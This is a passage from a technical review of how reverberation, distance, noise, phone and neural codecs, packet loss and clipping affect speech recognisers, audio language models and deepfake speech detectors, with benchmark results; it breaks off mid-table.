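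Progress on the dinner parties has since been slow. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 challenges and found that even the best systems had error rates above 30% on the dinner parties. The best error rates on short office meetings were around 11%. These rates also count words that a system assigns to the wrong speaker or the wrong time, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. When the CHiME-7 organisers told the systems who spoke when, errors on the dinner parties fell noticeably. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from separating the speakers rather than from the room's effect on each voice.

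Cornell and colleagues also describe how a system adjusted to one kind of recording can do worse on another. One CHiME-7 system did better than any other on four-person dinner parties, but in two-person interviews it often detected too many speakers, which raised its error rate.

The 2026 CHiME-9 challenge included an even harder task. In *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark*, Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues (2025) recorded up to eight people holding up to four conversations around one table, in ten different rooms. The systems received audio and video from a single panoramic camera, 50 centimetres to two metres from the speakers. Audio-only baselines had a word error rate above 100%, while the best baseline that also used video reached 49.9%.

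Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *The USTC-NERCSLIP Systems for the CHiME-9 MCoRec Challenge*) reduced the WER to 31.4% on the same development recordings, and Klement, Polok and colleagues (2026, *BUT System Description for CHiME-9 MCoRec Challenge*) reduced it to 33.7%. Klement and colleagues came second on the final test, with a WER 0.16 percentage points higher than the best system's. But people talked over one another more than 90% of the time, so these results show little about the effect of distance or reverberation alone.

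A second CHiME-9 task, for hearing aids and smart glasses, was to make conversation partners easier to hear in a noisy cafeteria. *CHiME-9 ECHI* (Sutherland, Kuebert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems improved both intelligibility and sound quality for listeners. The automatic measures of speech quality and intelligibility didn't reflect how well the listeners did, so a developer who relied on those measures alone could have chosen the wrong system.

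### How researchers simulate a room

To find out how much the room itself contributes, researchers need the same speech in many rooms, with no change in the words or voices. They can get it by convolving dry recordings with simulated impulse responses. A widely used way to calculate these is the *image-source method*, which Allen and Berkley published in 1979. It treats a reflection as if it came from a mirror image of the speaker behind the wall. *Leveraging Geometrical Acoustic Simulations of Spatial Room Impulse Responses* (2023) sets out the steps:

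1. Define the shape of the room, the positions of speaker and microphone, and how much sound each surface absorbs.
2. Mirror the speaker in every surface. Mirroring the images again gives paths with more bounces.
3. Work out the distance from each image to the microphone. It determines how late the sound arrives and, together with the absorption at each bounce, how weak it is.
4. Add up all the arrivals.

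As a formula, this is

$$h_r(t) = \sum_i \frac{\beta_i}{4 \pi d_i}\, \delta\left(t - \frac{d_i}{c}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from image $i$ to the microphone, $c$ the speed of sound, $\beta_i$ the share of the amplitude that survives the bounces, and $\delta$ a single click.

Suppose the speaker and the phone are two metres apart and each is one metre from the same wall. The speaker's mirror image is one metre behind the wall and 2.83 metres from the phone. The reflected sound therefore arrives 2.4 milliseconds after the direct sound. The longer path alone reduces its amplitude to 71% of the direct sound's, and if the wall reflects 90% of the amplitude, that falls to 64%.

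The method is particularly fast for rectangular rooms. *Open-loop multi-channel inversion of room impulse response* (2011) explains that symmetry gives the positions of all the images in advance, and that every image contributes unless something in the room blocks it. In an L-shaped room, some images contribute nothing, and checking for them takes extra time.

The image-source method is fast but less realistic. *Synthetic Wave-Geometric Impulse Responses for Improved Speech Dereverberation* (2022) notes that it assumes walls reflect sound as a mirror reflects light. A bookcase, however, scatters sound in many directions. *Path tracing*, which follows many randomly chosen paths through the room, can include this scattering.

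Both methods belong to *geometrical acoustics*, which treats sound as rays. *Improving multichannel speech enhancement through accurate room-acoustic simulations* (2026) lists two effects that such methods don't inherently include. One is *diffraction*, the bending of sound around edges, which lets a phone behind a cupboard door pick up a voice. The other is *room modes*, the frequencies at which sound between the walls reinforces itself. For two walls four metres apart, the lowest mode is about 43 hertz, and the others are multiples of it. A deep voice can therefore sound much louder in one corner than in the middle of the room.

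*Wave-based* methods include both effects because they solve the wave equation for the whole room, but they need a lot of computation. On a regular grid, doubling the highest frequency takes about 16 times as much work, because the spacing must be halved in all three dimensions and so must the time step. In 2019, *Improving Reverberant Speech Training Using Diffuse Acoustic Simulation* described wave-based methods as feasible only for low frequencies and small scenes. *Improving multichannel speech enhancement through accurate room-acoustic simulations* reports that faster software has since made larger simulations practical. *Hybrid* methods save time by using a wave-based calculation below a chosen frequency and geometrical acoustics above it.

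*Treble10* (Mullins, Götz and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 3,000 downloadable impulse responses for ten furnished rooms. The researchers produced them with a hybrid method, using software from Treble Technologies, where several of the team work.

### FFASR: the same sentences in different conditions

The same software produced the rooms for *FFASR*, a far-field speech recognition benchmark that Saini, Bezzam and colleagues published in September 2026. Seven of the eight authors work for Treble, and the eighth works for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

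Fifteen people, thirteen of them non-native speakers of English, each read 80 sentences in an *anechoic chamber*, a room with almost no reflections. After discarding recordings with mistakes or defects, the researchers had 889 left. They convolved these with impulse responses from 14 simulated rooms, including living rooms, offices, classrooms and restaurants. In the simulations, the speaker was on average four metres from the microphone, and the average reverberation time was 0.6 seconds.

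The researchers then added one or two sources of noise, each with its own path through the room. They also imitated a small device by removing frequencies below about 70 hertz and adding a little hiss. Finally, they measured the SNR at the microphone and sorted the recordings into three ranges, with gaps between them so that a small change in the simulation wouldn't move a recording from one range to another.

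The test audio stays private, which prevents developers from training a model on it. Developers submit their models, and the benchmark runs them on its own computers. For this reason, it excludes commercial recognisers that are available only as an online service, since testing them would mean sending out the audio. At the time of the paper, 24 publicly released systems had taken part. The table gives the results for the leading 15 in all nine conditions:

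| Condition | Mean WER | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the microphone, no room or noise | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| In a room, SNR of 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| In a room, SNR of 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| In a room, SNR of −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |
| Moving speaker, SNR of 14 dB or more | 11.5% | 8.2% | 16.8% |
| Moving speaker, SNR of 8 to 12 dB | 23.2% | 15.3% | 32.3% |
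| Moving speaker, SNR of −2 to 6 dB | 43.5% | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| Office, measured impulse responses | 29.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% |
| Office, simulated impulse responses | 27.7% | 18.6% | 42.6% |

The mean word error rate rises from 4.4% near the microphone to 41.3% at the lowest signal-to-noise ratio, or about two errors for every five words. The same people speak in every condition, so differences in voice or accent don't explain the rise.

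Noise and reverberation act together in these results, although Saini and colleagues describe each condition as varying a single acoustic factor. The step from 4.4% to 10.1% adds reflections, distance, noise and the imitation device at once, and no condition contains reverberation alone. The three SNR ranges may also differ in more than noise. The researchers sorted the recordings by the SNR measured at the microphone, where a distant speaker is quieter, so the lowest range probably contains more distant speakers. Their SNR also counts reflections as part of the voice, so two recordings with the same SNR can have very different direct-to-reverberant ratios.

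The differences between systems also grow. The best and worst of the 15 are only 1.6 points apart near the microphone, but almost 29 points apart at the lowest SNR. A developer who compared them on clean speech might see no important difference and pick a system that makes twice as many errors in a noisy living room.

Heavily compressed systems, such as reduced versions of OpenAI's Whisper, matched the others on speech recorded near the microphone but fell furthest behind when the signal-to-noise ratio was low. Larger systems did better. Saini and colleagues caution that a small model with better training might not have this weakness.

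### Moving speakers and invented text

Saini and colleagues simulated a walking speaker by replacing the room's fixed impulse response with one that changes along a path through the room. At similar SNRs, movement raised the mean WER by 1.3 points in the highest SNR range, 2.7 in the middle and 2.2 in the lowest.

They had expected movement to do the most harm at the lowest SNR, but its effect there was smaller, possibly because noise already causes most of the errors and hides those that movement would add. The comparison is approximate because walking changes the speaker's distance from the microphone, which can shift the same scene into a different SNR range.

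The most extreme failures came from two small Whisper models outside the leading 15. Both had a WER below 10% on clean speech, but at the lowest SNR it rose to 117% for Whisper-base and 137% for Whisper-tiny. An empty transcript has a WER of 100%, so both models scored worse than if they had written nothing. Most of their errors were insertions. During noise or very quiet passages, they repeated phrases or produced whole sentences that nobody had spoken. An invented sentence in meeting minutes could do more harm than a gap, because a reader has no reason to doubt it.

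### How closely the simulation matches a real office

A simulated room is a useful test only if recognisers make about as many errors in it as in the real one. Saini and colleagues checked this in one office with three levels of reverberation. RT60 was about 0.9 seconds with bare brick walls, 0.6 with furniture and 0.3 with sound-absorbing panels. They compared 44 measured impulse responses with simulated ones for the same positions.

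The mean WER was 29.0% with the measured responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones. For individual systems, the two results differed by an average of 1.7 points in either direction. The paper doesn't give the noise level for this comparison, so the 29.0% can't show how much harm reverberation alone causes.

Saini and colleagues' 95% interval for the average difference runs from 0.7 to 1.9 points, which suggests that the simulated office was slightly too easy for these systems, although they describe the differences as roughly centred on zero. This average difference is small compared with the rise from 4.4% to 41.3%, but the gap was as large as 12.7 points for some less robust systems.

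The office comparison supports using the simulator for rooms like that office. It is weaker evidence for the benchmark's other rooms, because FFASR has no measurements to compare with its simulated restaurants, classrooms and living rooms. Most of the authors work for the company that makes the simulator, so measurements by other researchers in such rooms would be especially valuable.

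## What do phone lines, codecs and clipping do to recognition?

Phone lines, codecs and clipping permanently discard parts of the speech signal, whereas reverberation smears it over time. The recogniser receives only what remains.

### What a phone line leaves out

Traditional phone lines carry 8,000 samples a second, so they transmit nothing above 4,000 hertz. Many recognisers expect 16,000 samples a second, but converting a call to that rate doesn't restore the missing frequencies.

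Suppose a recogniser uses 80 mel bands that span 0 to 8,000 hertz. On the mel scale, 4,000 hertz is 2,146 mels and 8,000 hertz is 2,840, so frequencies above 4,000 hertz take up 24% of the scale, or about 20 bands. These bands are empty during a phone call. Many phone channels stop at 3,400 hertz, which empties about 24 bands. An "s" has much of its energy in those bands, so people find it hard to tell "sail" from "fail" over the phone.

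A filter cannot restore the frequencies a phone line removes, because it only multiplies each frequency by some factor. If a microphone reduces 5,000 hertz to a tenth of its amplitude, multiplying by ten restores it, but also makes any hiss added after the microphone ten times stronger. If the phone line reduces it to zero, multiplying leaves it at zero. More elaborate software cannot recover the lost sound either. If two recordings of "sail" and "fail" differed only above 4,000 hertz, they would be identical after passing through the line, and a program could only guess the word from its context.

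Neural networks can fill in missing frequencies with plausible sound, but that doesn't necessarily help a recogniser. In *Factors affecting ASR performance*, Basu, K J and colleagues (2026) reduced Hindi speech to 8,000 or 4,000 samples a second and converted it back to 16,000. Restoring the speech with two neural programs, VoiceFixer and AudioSR, led to more recognition errors than ordinary resampling, although the output sounded better. Basu and colleagues suspect that the programs add natural-sounding detail that misleads the recogniser.

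### How codecs save bits

Most traditional phone calls still use G.711, a codec from the 1970s. Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025), who work for Infobip, report in *On the Language and Gender Biases* that G.711 handled more than 99% of about 4.3 billion calls on the company's platform in the second half of 2024.

G.711 stores each sample in 8 bits, which allows only 256 levels. It spaces the levels unevenly, so that quiet samples get finer steps than loud ones. In one of its two versions, the spacing approximately follows

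$$F(x) = \text{sgn}(x)\, \frac{\ln(1 + 255|x|)}{\ln 256}$$

where $x$ is the sample as a fraction of the maximum. The codec rounds $F(x)$ to the nearest level, and the receiver reverses the formula. With equal steps, each step would be 0.8% of the maximum, nearly as large as a quiet sample at 1%. With G.711, the step at that point is only about 0.06%, while near the maximum it is about 4%.

The spacing of the rounding steps affects recognition. When Basu and colleagues rounded speech to equal steps, error rates hardly changed at 12 or 10 bits but rose sharply at 8 bits and below. G.711 also uses 8 bits, but with unequal steps, and most recognisers handle it well, as later results in this section show.

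Mobile codecs such as GSM and AMR use far fewer bits. AMR's highest setting for narrowband calls is 12.2 kilobits a second, against 64 for G.711, which leaves about 1.5 bits per sample. That is too few to describe each sample separately, so these codecs describe how a voice could have produced the sound. They predict each sample from the previous ones:

$$s(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k\, s(t-k) + e(t)$$

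The coefficients $a_k$ describe the resonances of the throat and mouth, which change slowly enough that one set of coefficients works for a frame of about 20 milliseconds. The remainder $e(t)$ contains what the prediction misses, including the pulses from the vocal cords. The codec sends the coefficients and a rough version of the remainder. GSM's original codec, for example, keeps only about every third value of the remainder. Because the codec models a single voice, background sound such as a refrigerator's hum or a second speaker can come out distorted.

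MP3 and AAC use *perceptual coding*, which relies on the limits of human hearing. A loud tone can make a quieter one at a nearby frequency inaudible, so the codec uses few bits for the quieter one or drops it. Opus, a common codec for internet calls, combines perceptual coding with a speech model. A recogniser doesn't share the limits of human hearing, and the logarithm in its spectrogram turns the loss of a very quiet sound into a large change in the spectrogram's values.

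The best codec for listeners is not always the best for a recogniser. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) compared people with recognisers on speech that contained bursts of transmission errors. People did better with a wideband version of AMR than with a codec for emergency radio, regardless of burst length, but OpenAI's Whisper did better with the radio codec when the bursts were short.

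Altwlkany and colleagues found that codecs lowered an automatic estimate of sound quality more for women's voices than for men's, and that the gap was largest with traditional phone codecs. They did not measure recognition errors.

### Lost packets

Internet calls divide speech into packets, some of which arrive too late or not at all. Losses often come in bursts. The recorded loss patterns in *Self-Supervised Test-Time Tuning for Packet Loss Concealment* (2026) range from 0% to 70.5% loss, with bursts of 1 to 28 frames. If a frame lasts 20 milliseconds, the longest burst removes more than half a second of speech, which is long enough to contain the whole word "stop".

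When packets are lost, the receiver can fill the gap with silence, repeat the last packet, or generate speech that fits the surroundings. Silence is the simplest option, but it received the lowest scores on every quality measure in *On Improving Error Resilience of Neural End-to-End Speech Coders* (2024). *UniPASE* (2026), which uses a generative model, found that the share of lost packets affected quality more than the length of the longest burst did, but that heavy losses were generally easier to repair than long bursts. One likely reason is that scattered losses leave part of each speech sound in place, while a long burst can remove an entire sound.

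Generated speech, like restored high frequencies, can sound natural but contain the wrong word. *Enhanced ASR Robustness to Packet Loss with a Front-End Adaptation Network* (2024) notes that most research on packet-loss concealment aims at sound quality rather than recognition. Adjusting the recogniser instead can have side effects. After adjustment, one recogniser in that study improved on speech with lost packets but could no longer handle several languages and did worse on undamaged English from a different collection.

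### Clipping

Clipping replaces every sample beyond a limit $c$ with the limit itself:

$$y(t) = \max\big(-c,\ \min(c,\ x(t))\big)$$

Clipping limits every sample to the range from $-c$ to $c$. The height of each peak is lost, because samples of $1.1c$ and $3c$ both become $c$. The flattened peaks also create new frequencies. A very heavily clipped pure tone of 200 hertz approaches a square wave, with added tones at 600 hertz (a third as strong), 1,000 hertz (a fifth as strong) and so on. In speech, the added frequencies fall in the same bands as the voice and change from moment to moment, so subtracting a constant from each band can't remove them.

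Turning the volume down afterwards doesn't help either. It makes the recording quieter, but the peaks stay flat.

### Is the narrow band or the compression to blame?

The effects vary by task. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) measured how precisely software can locate the start and end of each word. Most of the added error on phone audio came from the narrow frequency band, which alone added 6.1 milliseconds to one model's error. Among the codecs, AMR had the largest remaining effect, with an average error of 12.9 milliseconds compared with 10.5 on clean speech. Training on AMR audio barely reduced the error, so the codec had probably discarded information that the model needed.

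For Hindi speech recognition, compression seems to have mattered more than limited bandwidth. Basu and colleagues found that removing everything above 3,400 hertz left the word error rate close to that of the original audio. Opus raised it only slightly, while GSM consistently raised it. They conclude that limited bandwidth is the most serious problem, but their narrowband test suggests that GSM's compression is. The different tasks may explain the different answers. A recogniser can often infer a missing "s" from the rest of the word, but the rest of the word gives little information about exactly when the "s" began.

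Codecs barely affected speaker verification in *InterBias-SV* (2026). Averaged over twelve models, the equal error rate for native English speakers was 10.9% on clean audio, 10.5% with GSM, 10.6% with AMR, 11.3% with Opus and 11.5% with G.711. The models differed from one another far more than these averages do, so the small improvements with GSM and AMR are probably not meaningful.

### WildASR: one distortion at a time

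*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, March 2026) introduces WildASR, a benchmark that tests speech recognition on audio affected by phone codecs and other distortions. The researchers work at Boson AI, a company that develops speech models. WildASR also covers unusual speakers, such as children, and difficult speech, such as unfinished sentences, but this section discusses only its tests of recording conditions.

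All the speech comes from real people, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The tests of recording conditions use read sentences from a collection called FLEURS and conversations from MagicData. The researchers applied one distortion at a time, so the words and voices stay the same:

| Distortion | How they produced it |
|---|---|
| Reverberation | Simulated rooms with an RT60 of 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds |
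| Distance | A fixed simulated room, with the microphone 4, 8 or 16 metres away |
| G.711 and GSM | Conversion to 8,000 samples a second, the codec, then back to 16,000 |
| Noise gaps | Three or five bursts of steady noise between stretches of speech, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long |
| Clipping | A limit that flattens the largest 40% of samples, then restored loudness |

This clipping is severe. Most samples in speech are small, so a limit that affects 40% of them lies far below the peaks.

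Seven recognition systems took the test: Whisper Large V3, GPT-4o Transcribe, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen2-Audio, Nova 2 and Scribe V1. All date from 2025 or earlier, so newer systems may do better. For English, the results are word error rates. For the other languages they are character error rates, which count wrong characters in the same way. On read speech, the average results were as follows, with the increase in percentage points for each distortion:

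| Read speech | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate without distortion | 4.1% | 7.8% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Reverberation | +5.3 | +5.2 | +10.4 | +9.6 |
| Distance | +11.7 | +4.5 | +8.4 | +13.2 |
| G.711 | +6.3 | +0.8 | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| GSM | +1.1 | +1.6 | +5.4 | +2.0 |
| Noise gaps | +2.5 | +5.4 | +5.0 | +6.8 |
| Clipping | +11.5 | +10.1 | +8.5 | +12.5 |

Conversations were harder even without distortion, and most distortions did more harm to them:

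| Conversation | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate without distortion | 19.9% | 14.6% | 19.7% | 19.5% |
| Reverberation | +12.0 | +11.1 | +25.5 | +27.0 |
| Distance | +6.1 | +8.5 | +13.9 | +20.6 |
| G.711 | +0.6 | +2.3 | +9.4 | +5.3 |
| GSM | +3.0 | +10.4 | +14.1 | +28.0 |
| Noise gaps | +67.7 | +10.3 | +118.9 | +121.0 |
| Clipping | +10.7 | +22.7 | +32.3 | +27.0 |

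GSM adds 1.1 points to the error rate for read English but 28.0 points for Korean conversation. Language alone can't explain the difference, because GSM adds only 2.0 points for read Korean. A company that tested its phone assistant on read English would badly underestimate the errors in a Korean call centre.

The noise gaps contain no speech and don't mask any, but they raised the error rate for Japanese and Korean conversation to about 140%. Because that rate exceeds 100%, some systems must have output text that nobody spoke, as small Whisper models did in Saini and colleagues' far-field tests.

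People had much less trouble. Independent annotators who transcribed samples from WildASR had an average error rate of 4.7%. The paper doesn't break that figure down by distortion, so it doesn't show how well people understood the clipped or GSM speech.

Averages over seven systems can also mislead. For read English, the published results for each system give:

| Distortion | Mean increase | Median increase | Largest increase |
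|---|---|---|---|
| Reverberation | 5.3 | 2.3 | 25.0 (Nova 2) |
| Distance | 11.7 | 2.9 | 65.0 (Nova 2) |
| G.711 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 42.5 (Qwen2-Audio) |
| GSM | 1.1 | 0.7 | 3.0 (Qwen2-Audio) |
| Noise gaps | 2.5 | 1.7 | 7.7 (Scribe V1) |
| Clipping | 11.5 | 4.3 | 54.4 (Nova 2) |

Almost all of the 6.3-point average increase in error with G.711 on read English comes from Qwen2-Audio, whose error rate rose from 5.8% to 48.3%. The other six systems changed by between −0.1 and +0.6 points, so this one result makes G.711 look worse than GSM in the averages. Information lost in G.711 is an unlikely cause, since Qwen2-Audio's error rate was only 8.8% with GSM, which compresses more heavily. One failed transcript of phone audio in the paper repeats the label "sigh" over and over, and occasional repetition like this could produce such a jump.

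For conversation, Tay and colleagues report each system's results only as averages across languages, so the 28.0 points for Korean conversation may also come largely from one or two systems. The comparison between languages is also uncertain because each language has its own conversations, which may differ in recording quality and topic.

### Neural codecs: compression and model input

A *neural codec* learns from examples how to compress audio. Tseng and Harwath (2025) describe a common design in *Probing the Robustness Properties of Neural Speech Codecs*. An encoder network turns each short frame of sound into a list of numbers, a quantiser replaces the list with entries from fixed tables called *codebooks*, and a decoder network turns those entries back into sound.

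The quantiser works in stages. Suppose a frame consists of the single number 0.73, and the first codebook contains 0, 0.5 and 1. The nearest entry is 0.5, which leaves 0.23. If the second codebook contains −0.2, 0 and 0.2, the nearest entry is 0.2. The codec sends the positions of the two entries, and the receiver adds them to get 0.7. With $f_N$ frames a second, $k$ codebooks and $C$ entries in each, the bitrate is

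$$R = f_N \cdot k \cdot \log_2 C$$

EnCodec, a widely used neural codec, produces 75 frames a second and has 1,024 entries per codebook. With eight codebooks, it needs 6,000 bits a second, less than a tenth of G.711's bitrate.

Neural codecs also matter because the positions of the entries can serve as *tokens*, the discrete units that a language model takes as input and predicts. Some audio language models therefore receive codec tokens instead of a spectrogram. Chung, Chen and Lee (2026) point out in *LLM-Codec* that developers train codecs to reproduce a waveform, not to produce tokens that a language model can easily predict.

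Small acoustic changes can also cause large jumps in the tokens. Suppose a new microphone raises the number in the example from 0.73 to 0.77. The nearest entry in the first codebook is now 1, which leaves −0.23, and the nearest entry in the second is −0.2. Both tokens change, although the restored value moves only from 0.7 to 0.8. *StableToken* (2025) reports this kind of instability in tokenizers for speech language models.

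Park, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens*, measured how noise changes the tokens produced by 13 codecs. They added noise as strong as the speech and counted the edits needed to turn the clean token sequence into the noisy one. The edits averaged 66% to 100% of the clean sequence's length. With white noise, most codecs that quantise in stages repeated tokens more often. With recorded noise from places such as cafeterias and buses, most of them produced more varied and less predictable sequences.

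A changed token isn't necessarily a mistake, because a codec that reproduces noise faithfully has to encode it. Park and colleagues tested only one very high noise level, and they didn't test reverberation or a change of microphone. Their results show how much the input to a language model can change, but not how many of its answers would change as a result.

Tseng and Harwath tested five neural codecs by compressing speech with them and running recognisers on the decompressed sound. DAC, at its highest bitrate, added the least damage to noisy or reverberant speech, but at 3 kilobits a second EnCodec did better than DAC in most conditions. All five codecs weakened frequencies above 2,000 hertz.

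If a codec is linear, coding a voice and a noise together gives the same result as coding them separately and adding the outputs. None of the codecs tested fully met this condition, although most came closer at higher bitrates. A neural codec may therefore distort a voice in a kitchen differently when the refrigerator is running.

### How compression changes a model's answers

Ivry (2026), in *Task-Aware Answer Preservation Under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models*, asked audio language models the same multiple-choice questions about original and compressed recordings. In the EnCodec tests, the models received decoded audio, so the results show the effects of compression, not of using the codec's tokens as input.

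With audio coded at 1.5 kilobits a second, Qwen2-Audio lost 2.99 percentage points of accuracy overall on a test of spoken language, but 25.00 points on questions about emotion. MiniCPM-o lost 3.02 points overall and 20.21 on recognising non-verbal sounds. The test used 3,812 recordings for 47 types of question, about 80 per type on average, so the losses on single types are imprecise, but they are still too large to ignore for a developer whose product has to recognise upset callers.

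Different ways of shortening or compressing audio also damage different abilities. Ivry compared EnCodec at 3 kilobits a second with a simple method that drops some one-second pieces of the recording. For Qwen2-Audio, the losses in percentage points were:

| Method | All questions | Speech | Other sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping about 12% of the recording | 2.46 | 4.67 | 1.51 |
| EnCodec at 3 kilobits a second | 2.63 | 0.45 | 4.98 |

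Overall losses are almost the same, but dropping pieces mostly affects questions about speech, perhaps because a missing second can contain the word that matters. EnCodec keeps the full length of the recording and hardly affects those questions, but it hurts performance more on questions about other sounds. At 12 kilobits a second, the overall loss from EnCodec fell to about half a point for both models, too small to distinguish from zero.

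## Why do detectors of fake and replayed speech fail on new channels?

Detectors of fake and replayed speech rely on faint traces left by speech synthesis or by the loudspeaker that replayed a recording. A channel can change these traces while leaving the words clear. When a phone line removes an "s", a speech recogniser can often infer it from the rest of the word, but a detector has no similar context from which to infer a missing trace.

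### Two kinds of error

A channel can erase the traces of synthesis, so a detector labels fake speech as genuine. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) cites earlier work that found the most useful traces at high frequencies, which a phone line removes. A channel can also add similar traces to genuine speech, so the detector labels it fake. Low-bitrate codecs are likely to do this, because they rebuild a voice from a compact description, much as a synthesiser does.

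When a bank checks callers' voices, a detector can wrongly accept a criminal with a cloned voice or wrongly reject a customer on a poor line. The equal error rate (EER) is measured at the threshold where these two errors are equally frequent, so it can't show which one a channel causes.

Suppose a detector gives genuine speech a score of about 5 and fakes about −5, and the bank accepts anything above 0. A codec then lowers the scores to −4 for genuine speech and −9 for fakes. The two groups are still well separated, so the EER stays low, but the bank now rejects every genuine caller.

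### Phone codecs and speech found online

Much of the research uses data from ASVspoof, a series of challenges on detecting fake speech that began in 2015. The early recordings of synthetic speech were clean. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2021 challenge, for which the organisers sent genuine and fake speech through real telephone systems. One of the seven conditions had no transmission, five used internet calls with the codecs G.711 (both versions), G.722, GSM and Opus, and one used the public telephone network. Each condition had the same balance of speakers and synthesis methods, so differences between conditions reflect the transmission.

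Participants could train only on clean speech from the 2019 challenge, but they could compress it themselves. *UR Channel-Robust Synthetic Speech Detection System for ASVspoof 2021* (2021) describes one entry that compressed this speech with landline, mobile and internet codecs, because a detector should not treat transmission damage as a sign of synthesis.

Liu and colleagues concluded that the detectors performed well under the telephone conditions but less well in two other tasks. In the task with MP3 and similar formats, they had some resistance to compression but generalised poorly to speech from other collections. In the replay task, detectors trained on simulated rooms were not robust in real ones.

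In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) trained twelve types of network on ASVspoof 2019 data, then tested them on In-the-Wild, a collection of 37.9 hours of online recordings of 58 politicians and celebrities. The network with the lowest equal error rate (EER) on ASVspoof, 1.2%, had an EER of 37.2% on the online recordings. The lowest EER on those recordings was 33.9%, and training on all the ASVspoof 2019 data only reduced it to 33.1%.

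Many results were worse than guessing, and one EER reached 91.1%. Reversing that network's decisions would have cut its error rate to 8.9%, so it did separate genuine speech from fake, but with the labels swapped. Perhaps the flaws it used to identify fakes were more common in the genuine speeches and podcasts than in the fakes. The test can't confirm this, because the speakers, synthesis methods and channels all changed at once.

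Newer detectors do far better on the same recordings. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Abdullah, Khan and Malik, 2026) reports an EER of 1.3% for a detector built on a large pretrained speech model. But after the recordings were compressed with seven neural codecs, its average EER rose to 27.8%.

### More varied training data

The ASVspoof 5 data are much more varied. They contain crowdsourced speech from about 2,000 people in diverse acoustic conditions, and attacks generated by 32 algorithms (Lysikova, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026, *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing*).

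Adding the ASVspoof 5 recordings to a training set doesn't always help. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025), doing so improved results on some test sets but worsened results on others, including In-the-Wild and, unexpectedly, ASVspoof 5 itself. The best version left these recordings out of its training set and learned from a second model trained only on them.

*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that two problems limit detectors. The first is that no training set can cover every combination of synthesiser and channel, although more data can reduce this gap. The second is that real and synthetic speech become more alike as synthesisers improve and channels blur the differences. More data can't help once those differences are missing from the recording.

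### Rankings change with the channel

Lysikova and colleagues tested nine publicly available detectors on RuASD, their collection of Russian speech. It contains fakes from 37 synthesis systems and genuine speech from ten existing sources. For each kind of distortion, they altered 3,000 recordings. The table gives the EER of five of the detectors:

| Condition | TCM-ADD | Arena-1B | Arena-500M | Wav2Vec 2.0 | Res2TCNGuard |
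|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.3% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 22.8% | 37.3% |
| MP3 | 18.7% | 19.1% | 17.1% | 27.0% | 32.2% |
| AMR | 37.2% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 21.2% | 27.1% |
| G.711 (A-law) | 27.0% | 33.1% | 23.7% | 24.2% | 33.1% |
| Noise | 29.2% | 44.6% | 36.0% | 29.2% | 33.0% |
| Reverberation | 45.6% | 48.2% | 31.9% | 33.1% | 33.2% |
| Reverberation and noise | 51.1% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 36.5% | 32.4% |

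TCM-ADD was the best of the nine detectors on clean speech but no better than guessing on speech with reverberation and noise. Res2TCNGuard, the worst on clean speech, did best with reverberation and noise but still got about one recording in three wrong. Arena-1B had the lowest error with AMR, a mobile phone codec, but was close to guessing in reverberant rooms. A bank that picked a detector from the clean results could therefore make a poor choice for callers on speakerphone.

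Comparisons are safer within a row than between rows, because each condition contains different recordings. For example, Arena-1B has a lower error with AMR than on clean speech, but this doesn't show that AMR makes fakes easier to detect.

SLS with XLS-R, a detector not included in the table, had an EER of 22.1% on clean speech but between 46% and 53% in every altered condition, even with MP3 alone. When Abdullah and colleagues tested a detector of the same design on In-the-Wild, conventional compression at 96 kilobits per second raised its EER only from 7.5% to 9.2%. The uniform failure of SLS on RuASD may therefore come from a processing step that the altered recordings share rather than from the distortions.

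### Does a codec change genuine speech or fakes?

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, separate the effects on the two classes by compressing only one of them at a time. With $B$ for genuine recordings, $S$ for fakes and $C$ for the codec, they calculate

$$H_1 = \text{EER}\big(C(B),\, S\big), \qquad H_2 = \text{EER}\big(B,\, C(S)\big)$$

$H_1$ is high when compressed genuine speech resembles uncompressed fakes, and $H_2$ is high when compressed fakes resemble uncompressed genuine speech. In the bank example, $H_1$ compares scores of about −4 and −5, which overlap if individual scores vary by a few points. $H_2$ compares 5 with −9, which are easy to tell apart. The codec therefore harms genuine callers by making their speech score like fakes.

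At low bitrates, the neural codecs DAC and EnCodec made AASIST, a widely used detector, more likely to mistake genuine speech for fake. X-Codec, a neural codec that also encodes information about meaning, left genuine speech recognisable as genuine but weakened the evidence in fakes. Bitrate alone is therefore not enough to predict which error will increase.

Kim and colleagues caution that a low $H_2$ doesn't prove that a codec preserves the traces of synthesis, because the codec may replace them with its own traces, which also make the speech look fake.

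They propose changing the codec instead of the detector. They added 1.3 million trainable parameters to DAC, less than 2% of its size, and left the original ones unchanged. Training rewarded good sound quality, but also penalised the codec if AASIST could no longer classify the decoded speech correctly by a set margin. At 0.5 kilobits a second, less than a hundredth of G.711's bitrate, the results were:

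| Detector | Role | EER with original DAC | EER with modified DAC |
|---|---|---|---|
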